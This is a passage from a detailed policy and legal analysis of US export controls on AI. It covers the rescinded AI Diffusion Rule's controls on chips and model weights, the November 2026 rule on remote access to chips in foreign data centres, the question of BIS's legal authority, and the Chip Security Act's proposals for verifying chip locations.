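A country could double its allocation by giving the US government security assurances. Approved companies had separate allocations, which BIS sized to lag about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. American cloud companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place at most 7 percent in any one country of the middle tier.

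BIS intended these limits to let middle-tier countries develop all but the most advanced models. At 35 percent of peak speed, a buyer with 1,700 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. A single developer using a whole country's allocation could do so in about 67 days, although many buyers would have shared the chips. The limits look strict compared with the later policy for China. The 500,000 H200s in the example above would have ten times the computing power that the rule allocated to a middle-tier country for three years, not counting what the country's approved companies could buy.

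### From the chip to the weights

The rule's preamble explains why BIS thought that controls on chips could also support a control on models:

1. A model's structure and code are often public, or others can work them out, but the model produces meaningless output without its trained weights.
2. A foreign government or criminal group can obtain weights either by training a model or by copying the weights of an existing one.
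3. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, so limits on large shipments also limit training.
4. Copying takes only ordinary computers. Chip controls cannot prevent it, so the weights need a control of their own.
5. Nobody can train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and many foreign developers use chips made with American technology. American law can therefore cover the weights they produce.

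The last step is the most ambitious. BIS supported it with a new list entry and a new direct product rule.

The entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Parameters meant any values learned in training. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It chose 10^26 because models trained with less were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. The control would have affected few models at first, since Epoch AI knew of only two above the threshold by mid-2025.

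The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended American law to weights produced abroad through a direct product rule, section 734.9(l). The weights were covered if they met the description in 4E091 and came from a "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" that was itself subject to the EAR and on the list of controlled chips and computers. In effect, the bureau treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its machines and the weights as its product.

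The rule for weights depended on the rule for chips. Section 734.9(h) makes a chip made in Taiwan subject to the EAR only if it is going to a covered destination, and before 2025 these destinations did not include allied countries. The Diffusion Rule made every country a covered destination. Under that rule, a Taiwanese-made chip in a Norwegian data centre would have been subject to the EAR, and so would the weights of a large enough closed model trained on it.

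Suppose a French developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Norway. Without a licence, it could have moved the weights to its own data centre in Sweden, or to its own data centre in Brazil if the site met strict security standards. It would have needed a licence to send them to a Brazilian company or store them in China, and BIS would presumably have refused in both cases. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on hardware that BIS did not control would have made no difference. The rule would not have covered a developer using chips made entirely without American technology.

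Unlike a control on chips, this one would have applied to every copy of the weights, wherever it went and whatever machine held it. The chips mattered only during training. The French developer would still have needed permission to send the weights to Brazil even after selling all its H100s.

### What the control on weights left out

BIS did not control published weights. The National Law Review explained that the EAR do not generally cover published software and technology. BIS also argued that the benefits of open models for small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could fine-tune a published model without making it subject to the control if it used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the original training compute, whichever was higher.

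The entry also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The preamble describes this exemption in terms of how powerful a model is, but Note 2 to the entry exempted any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. This works only if equally capable models take similar amounts of compute to train, which is not true of Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4. Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, so if its estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations are all that someone needs, the exemption would cover nothing above 10^26, and Grok 4 would have stayed under control despite having a free equivalent. BIS might have solved this problem in its planned guidance, because "needed" could be read in other ways.

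The control also did not apply to using a model over the internet. A user in a middle-tier country could query a model through its developer's interface without anyone needing a licence, because the weights did not move. BIS wanted to control where weights were stored while leaving access to the models open.

Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national normally counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. A laboratory in California might therefore have needed a licence for each foreign researcher who worked with the weights, but BIS also exempted regular permanent employees of companies based in the first tier.

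Companies storing weights outside the first tier had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte weights file, six months means a constant rate of about 63 kilobytes per second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. These security conditions probably protected the weights better in practice than the licence requirement, which would not stop someone from stealing them.

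### Objections to the rule

The tiers attracted the most criticism. The European Commission complained that the rule treated EU members differently although they form a single market. Microsoft, which was building data centres in several middle-tier countries, argued that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers had few chips to offer in the short term, because Huawei made only a small share of the world's AI chips. The argument is stronger over a longer period, since a country that expects a shortage of American chips has a reason to help a competitor grow.

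The control on weights raised a different question about jurisdiction. A French company would have needed American permission to send its own model to a customer in Brazil because of the equipment a Taiwanese factory used to make the chips the model was trained on. BIS had already used similar reasoning for chips, but a chip is a direct physical product of that equipment, while weights also depend on the developer's data, methods and engineers. BIS limited its claim to the most advanced models, but if producing something on a controlled chip is enough to bring it under American law, the same argument could apply to a drug design or a weather forecast.

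The exemption for published weights also weakened the control. A developer needed a licence to share its weights with one hospital in India, but could publish them to everyone, including the Chinese military, without one. BIS could reply that few companies would publish a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence, and that restricting publication would raise constitutional free-speech objections. These points explain the exemption, but the control still depended on the leading developers wanting to keep their weights secret, which they would have done anyway.

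The Diffusion Rule left another gap by allowing developers to serve a model's answers over the internet to customers almost anywhere. A customer could use those answers to train a smaller model by distillation, with well under 10^26 operations.

BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might replace training compute. It justified presuming that license applications would be refused by noting that if someone diverted a set of weights even once, it would be hard to stop copies from spreading. That reasoning is sound, but the control would have been hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips but not weights that a developer sends abroad over an ordinary network connection, so enforcement would have depended mostly on companies' own records and on investigations after the event.

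### Rescission and the controls that remain

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, most of whose requirements were due to take effect two days later. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised a replacement.

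The replacement took eighteen months, and until then the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations without effect. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule mainly about rented computing power. In the new rule, BIS states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed provisions including the worldwide licence requirement for chips, entry 4E091, the direct product rule for weights, and the related exceptions and data centre approvals.

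BIS returned to controls on particular destinations and buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored the earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The rule sets a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies that BIS has approved in advance. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

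The rescission left no general American export control on model weights. A developer can send the weights of its most powerful closed model to a company in Brazil without a licence, although sending the H100s that trained it may require one. Sanctions and the EAR's restrictions on weapons and military uses still apply to particular recipients. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a May 2025 policy statement on applying the EAR's restrictions to AI training. Under it, a supplier may need a licence for chips if it knows that a customer will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of countries such as China. This requirement depends on the purpose of the training, not the amount of compute.

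The January 2026 policy on H200s also contains a narrow condition on weights. If the Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter makes this promise to get a licence for the chips, so BIS did not need to put weights on the control list. The condition does not mention publication, which is how several leading Chinese developers release their models. A developer that rented H200s and then published its weights would arguably have broken the condition by giving them to undisclosed recipients. BIS could then refuse the exporter's next application, though it could not recall the weights.

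## Licensing remote access to computing power

A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre uses them over the internet, so no chip changes hands or crosses a border. Export law developed to control the movement of goods, so a Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could, on the usual reading of the rules, rent one in Malaysia or even in the United States. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. It is doubtful whether Congress has given BIS the power to do all of this.

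### Why renting chips needed no licence

BIS first set out its view of cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which apply the EAR to the facts a company describes. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

- In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to create controlled technology and downloads the result abroad.
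- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no licence for foreign IT staff who have access to controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it advised that letting people use software on a remote server does not export the software, provided they can't download it.

In 2009, BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the customer, so the service "would not be subject to the EAR". The concern then was the data a customer might produce. After October 2022 the concern was the chip, and the advice let customers remotely use chips that could not be exported to them without a license, which BIS probably did not foresee.

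Demand for AI chips rose in countries near China as Chinese demand fell. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers, partly because data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers and probably also because some of the chips went on to China.

BIS responded cautiously at first. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency's May 2025 policy statement on AI training treated supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies based in China as a "red flag" for weapons or military-intelligence use. A supplier must resolve a red flag before going ahead. BIS added that a foreign company training such models could be added to the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Ordinary commercial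 rentals still did not need a licence.

### The data centre control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 15 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments, here until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule.

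The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. It is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on what the recipient will do with the item. Anyone who exports a covered item, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if

1. the item is an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology (high-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count),
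2. it is going to a data centre abroad, in any country,
3. that data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" covered companies, and
4. the person sending it knows this.

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. A company is covered if it meets the 2023 headquarters test, which means that it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country. A German company's office in Shanghai is therefore presumably not covered. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies.

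Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the part that made the foreign direct product rule for chips apply worldwide. A Taiwanese-made H100 in a Norwegian data centre therefore remains under American jurisdiction.

Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s from a server company and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer. At about 15,800 TPP each, the 600 chips total 9.5 million TPP, and the server company can ship without a licence. A year later, the Chinese developer wants to increase its rental to 800 chips, which total 12.7 million TPP. The Norwegian operator now needs a licence, even if it did not import the chips itself. The same would apply if two unrelated Chinese companies rented 400 chips each, because the limit applies to the combined access of all covered companies.

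The operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between Oslo and Bergen if it runs the two sites together. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks, even if only digitally connected, let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system.

The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets them in the preamble to include a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a covered company, takes part in the training or supplies the company with models. The first two cases address an obvious workaround, having a friendly company in another country rent the chips. The third is much broader. Read literally, it could cover a French developer that runs its own model in Norway and sells access to a Chinese retailer, although the retailer never controls the chips.

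### What a seller has to find out

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. For section 744.24, BIS also expects a seller to collect evidence that it lacks such knowledge. The server company in the example must find out how the Norwegian operator checks its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of them. BIS included control to stop companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

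If the operator can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed to have knowledge and must resolve the matter before shipping. A seller normally has some reason not to ask awkward questions, since it can't be liable for what it doesn't know. This rule gives it a reason to ask, because knowing that 600 chips serve a Chinese customer is safer than having no information.

A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use will need authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular customers or destinations. The *de minimis* rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a little controlled American content, but they do not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove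 the licence requirement.

The rule may cause the most difficulty for operators that have promised customers confidentiality, because they must now give information about those customers to a hardware supplier, which may have its own cloud business.

### What the limit amounts to

According to the National Law Review's calculations, a data centre exceeds the limit with 758 H100s, 574 of AMD's MI325X chips, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each of which holds 72 newer chips. The rescinded Diffusion Rule let a buyer in most countries acquire more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. However, that rule counted the chips a buyer received, while the new limit counts only the capacity that covered companies can use.

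The training compute that this capacity allows follows from the Commission's formula for the AI Act. For 750 H100s at 35 percent of peak speed over 90 days,

750 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

That is a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply, and a fifth of the EU threshold. But the limit applies to speed, so a developer that keeps the chips for longer can perform more operations without needing a licence.

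| Amount of training compute | Time needed on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24, estimated) | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24, estimated) | 8½ months |
| EU threshold (10^25) | 15 months |
| State threshold (10^26) | 12 years |

A Chinese company willing to wait could therefore train a model comparable to the best Chinese models of early 2026 on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. Few developers would wait, because a model that takes eight months to train is likely to be out of date on release. The table also leaves out the experiments that come before a final run. The rule is better understood as a way to slow Chinese developers down and make them depend more on the chips they own.

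It also affects inference, since 750 chips could run only about twenty copies of a large model, which would be enough for many business customers but not for a popular chatbot.

The limit does not refer to models. A data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese weather service, but renting 700 to a Chinese laboratory training a model for cyberattacks stays below the limit. The older controls on weapons and military intelligence may still apply to the second rental. BIS chose a measure that a data centre can calculate from its own rental records, which makes the control much easier to follow than the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, but the limit applies regardless of whether the use is dangerous.

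A Chinese developer could also rent from several operators. Five unconnected data centres could each rent it 700 H100s without exceeding the limit. Together, the 3,500 chips would almost reach the EU threshold in 90 days. But using them for a single training run would be hard, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites could well make them linked data centres. Inference, experiments and synthetic data generation would be easier to divide because they need little communication between sites.

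Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and using a chip in a Texas data centre involves none of these. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not apply to computing power rented from a data centre in the United States. This is the rule's largest omission. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could lawfully seek replacement capacity in Virginia. American officials may prefer that, since they can inspect an American data centre and subpoena its records, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of denying Chinese developers the use of advanced chips.

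### Recommender systems and existing customers

The type of software matters only for one exception, which covers "commercial recommender systems" such as programs that suggest products to shoppers or videos to viewers. No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for such a system and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A program that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify even if it also makes recommendations, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains.

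BIS justifies the exception by saying that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception also exempts a large commercial use of rented chips. The word "exclusively" is a problem because retailers increasingly put a chat assistant beside their recommendations. An operator usually can't see which programs its customers are running, so it will probably have to rely on the customer's promise.

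Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit had received their chips before the rule existed. Under section 744.24(b)(3), those that want to continue must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these operators would violate by continuing without a licence. The threat is still effective because data centres have to replace their chips every few years, and an operator that loses access to Nvidia's next generation loses much of its business.

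The rule had not changed by 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described the controls as BIS had issued them.

### A new reading of the 2023 rule

In the November document, BIS also reads the 2023 headquarters test broadly. The test (section 744.23(a)(3)) covers chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS maintains that this phrase has always included both chips bought on the entity's behalf and chips in a data centre where the entity is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power.

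This test apparently has no minimum size. If a small data centre with 200 H100s rents 120 of them to a Chinese company, the rental comes to only 1.9 million TPP, far below the new limit. But on BIS's reading, anyone shipping those chips with knowledge of the arrangement has needed a licence since 2023.

The reading is defensible, because "for" is broader than "to" and it is natural to say that a building's chips are for a customer that takes most of its capacity. BIS's record is harder to reconcile with it. BIS never withdrew its 2009 advice, and in May 2025 it called training for Chinese companies on rented chips a red flag for weapons use, an odd description if that training already needed a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user. In June 2026 BIS answered questions about whether the 2023 requirement was still in force, and Holland & Knight (2026) summarised the answer as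 saying that the requirement covered items "destined to" entities headquartered in those countries. Five months later BIS denied that the control had ever been so limited.

Morrison Foerster calls these assertions about earlier deployments significant but "contestable". The effect on past sales matters because BIS wants companies to report their own violations. American courts generally do not let an agency punish a company under an interpretation it had no fair notice of, so a supplier that relied on the published advice would have a good defence. An operator that applies for a licence before February still takes a risk, because its application may reveal an arrangement that BIS considers unlawful from the start.

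### Whether BIS had the power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, along with certain activities of Americans. The Act does not mention remote access. In its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the data centre control a "logical extension" of its existing controls. This argument is more convincing for some parts of the rule than for others.

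The control on new shipments is the most legally secure. A server company in Texas that sends chips to Norway is exporting them in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long required licences for otherwise harmless goods if the exporter knows they will be used in a weapons programme. A rule based on who will rent the chips is similar. The 2009 advice is not a serious obstacle, because it concerned the cloud provider's service, not the sale of hardware to the provider.

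A change of use after delivery is a harder case. When the Norwegian operator increases its Chinese customer's share from 600 chips to 800, the chips stay in their racks and the operator still owns them. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a "transfer (in-country)". The EAR's long-standing definition supports BIS's reading, since it defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country and does not require the item to move. The objection is that the operator uses the chips to provide computing power both before and after the change. If each new customer changed the end use, cloud companies abroad would be making thousands of transfers a day, yet for fifteen years BIS assured them that they were not exporting anything. BIS can answer that only a change to the restricted use matters, but it still needs to explain why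 the customer's identity is part of the end use.

The 90-day deadline is the weakest part. A data centre that served a Chinese company above the limit before 19 November, and continues to do so, has not exported, re-exported or changed anything. If the Act covers only those acts, there seems to be nothing to license. BIS can refuse to license future chips for the operator, and its threat of "future export restrictions" may mean only that.

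### The Remote Access Security Act

The strongest evidence that BIS lacks authority for these controls is that their supporters in Congress have spent two years trying to pass a law that would authorise them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. WilmerHale reported in November that it had not become law, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

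The bill would add remote access alongside exports, re-exports and transfers throughout the 2018 Act. Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection and from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write the detailed rules and keep congressional committees informed, but it would not need the committees' approval.

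The bill is much broader than the November rule in one respect, because items under US jurisdiction include everything located in the United States. BIS could therefore require a licence before a Chinese company rents chips in Texas. It could also require licences for access to items other than AI chips. The Senate's version, introduced by Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden and two others, is more specific. It refers to training models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

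The bill's supporters argued that existing law did not cover remote access. In the House debate, Lawler stated that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". McCormick said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model by accessing advanced chips remotely. A summary of the 2024 bill, reposted as EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*, describes BIS as "not authorized" to act in such cases. BIS had urged Congress to pass the legislation, apparently because it thought a new statute was necessary.

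These statements are politically embarrassing for BIS, but their legal weight is limited. A judge would have to decide what the 2018 Act means, and members of a later Congress have no special knowledge of that. The US Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that failed bills are a dangerous basis for interpreting an earlier statute, because Congress may fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that existing law already covers the point. Some of the statements are also narrower than they seem. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access.

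The rule controls chips in foreign data centres according to who uses them, whereas the bill would let BIS control the use itself. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. A judge could therefore accept that BIS needs new legislation to regulate cloud computing in general, and still uphold its power to decide which data centres receive American chips. This seems the most likely outcome for new shipments, but the duties on operators that already hold the chips are much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

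### How far a court could review the rule

BIS may never have to fully defend its interpretation in court. Companies that object to an American regulation usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside rules that exceed an agency's authority or lack adequate reasons. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS actions from that law, including its provisions on judicial review and public consultation before a rule takes effect.

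A company can still challenge BIS on narrow grounds, by arguing that it violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that the listing was *ultra vires* because the 2018 Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company would have to show a clear violation of the statute, not just a better interpretation, and that it was unlikely to succeed.

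By that standard, BIS would probably win on new shipments and on changes of use, because its definition of a transfer gives it at least an arguable case. A challenge to the 90-day deadline is more likely to succeed, but a judge might decide that the threat of future restrictions is not yet an injury.

BIS has less protection if it tries to punish someone. It can impose a civil penalty only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and in a criminal case the defendant can argue that the statute does not cover what they did. The judge would interpret the Act independently and would normally resolve serious doubt in the defendant's favour. BIS therefore has a reason to enforce the rule by withholding licences rather than by prosecuting. If BIS can lawfully refuse the next shipment to a Malaysian data centre that depends on Nvidia, the data centre has little reason to seek a court ruling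 that it could have kept its Chinese customers.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

An earlier plan applied to the American cloud companies that the November rule leaves out. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring these companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

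In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10^26 operations on a very large group of connected chips. The Commerce Department could also have restricted accounts in particular countries or for particular customers.

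The proposal would have required providers to report information, whereas the November rule, section 744.24, requires them to get permission. The reporting duty also depended on what model the customer was training, not just on the hardware. Officials would have had a much better idea of how rented chips were being used, but providers would have had to know something about their customers' work, which cloud companies often promise not to examine. Verifying only customers' identities is less intrusive, though many providers argued that it would burden ordinary customers and drive some to foreign competitors.

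BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The reporting duty lost its basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order (see the timeline in Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The customer identification part rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, but BIS apparently never completed it either. A Chinese developer that rented 100,000 H100s in Texas for 90 days could pass 10^26 operations without needing a licence under section 744.24, and the duty to report the training run never came into force.

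## Location checks built into chips

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but the exporter usually loses control of the chip once it ships, and BIS has a small budget for checking whether it stays there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI chips sent abroad to include a way to detect illegal diversion to countries such as China. One option is for the chip to provide evidence of its location by responding to messages over the internet. Companies would still have the legal duty, but their compliance would depend partly on that evidence.

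### How a delay limits a distance

Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, a number unique to each device. The chip can use it to produce a digital signature, which others can check but cannot forge without the key. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this feature could support a location check:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and starts timing.
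2. The chip signs the message and returns it.
3. The server records the delay and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.

If the message contains a new random number each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The delay therefore sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

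*d = c × t / 2*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, all of which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. The chip may still not be in Malaysia, because Jakarta and Bangkok are also within 1,500 kilometres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several servers can narrow the area.

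The true distance is normally well below the limit because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign the message. A slow reply therefore does not show that the chip is far away. If a congested network in Malaysia stretched the round trip to 40 milliseconds, the limit would be 6,000 kilometres, which includes Beijing. The check would fail to confirm the chip's location, but it would not show that anyone had smuggled the chip.

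Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (software stored on the device) for location checks and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper figure is about the price of 370 H100s. They rate the method as highly effective and less invasive than sending inspectors. They accept that a determined operator could evade it, but think it is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s.

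Location checks work only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling typically happens in transit, often through a shell company in a third country that relabels the chips and then disappears. A chip that goes straight from a Malaysian port to Shenzhen may never respond to a landmark server. Officials can learn something from the lack of a response only if they know that the chip should have responded, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips.

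### What the Chip Security Act would require

The *Chip Security Act* has become more flexible since it was introduced in the US House in May 2025. The original bill (U.S. House, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip. In June 2026 its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a much longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others Commerce adds.

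The June version covers chips and computers listed under 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" entries, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. An H100 would need a mechanism, but a gaming card, an ordinary central processor or a network switch would not. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips in the United States. Manufacturers such as TSMC would have no duties unless they also designed the chips.

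A company could satisfy the requirement in several ways:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- location checks through a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds gives significant confidence.

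A large American cloud company could comply by certifying its own inventory, without any chip responding to a message. The technical check would matter more for independent data centres abroad. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, so companies would probably rely on firmware updates.

The versions also differ on who must report a diversion. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the original bill would have required companies authorised to export the chips to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its mechanism. The June version lets Commerce decide who must report. Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism, after a reasonable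 time for repairs, still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

Although the reporting duty in the June version is optional, it would have a better legal trigger, because a company can avoid credible information by not looking for it but can't avoid a failed location check that way. A failed check would require a report even without proof that anyone had smuggled the chip. Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Location checks need such a record.

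Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, and the rules would share that Act's exemption from most judicial review. Commerce could waive the requirements if foreign competition made them an undue burden, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. It would also have to report on whether chips with these mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls. Looser controls would give companies a commercial reason to adopt the mechanisms.

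### Later mechanisms and the kill switch clause

Commerce would have to study whether to strengthen the mechanisms, first within two years of enactment and then every year for three years. The 2025 bills explicitly included methods of verifying a chip's workload (the calculations it is running) and of reducing its performance or disabling it. The June version doesn't mention workloads, but it lets Commerce study any method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", which is broad enough to include workload verification. The study would have to estimate each method's effect on performance, its risk of new security flaws and the cost of defeating it. Commerce could then require the improvements in chips exported later.

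Supporters often stress what the bill rules out. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, states that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause in the June version says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working in certain places. The clause does not expressly forbid a kill switch, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

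Without a way to disable chips, officials can use location checks only to learn where chips are. If a chip turns up in China, they can investigate the exporter or refuse its next licence, but the chip will keep working.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill, H.R. 3447, on 26 March 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists the bill in that day's committee business. The Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. The approval only sent the bill to the full House.

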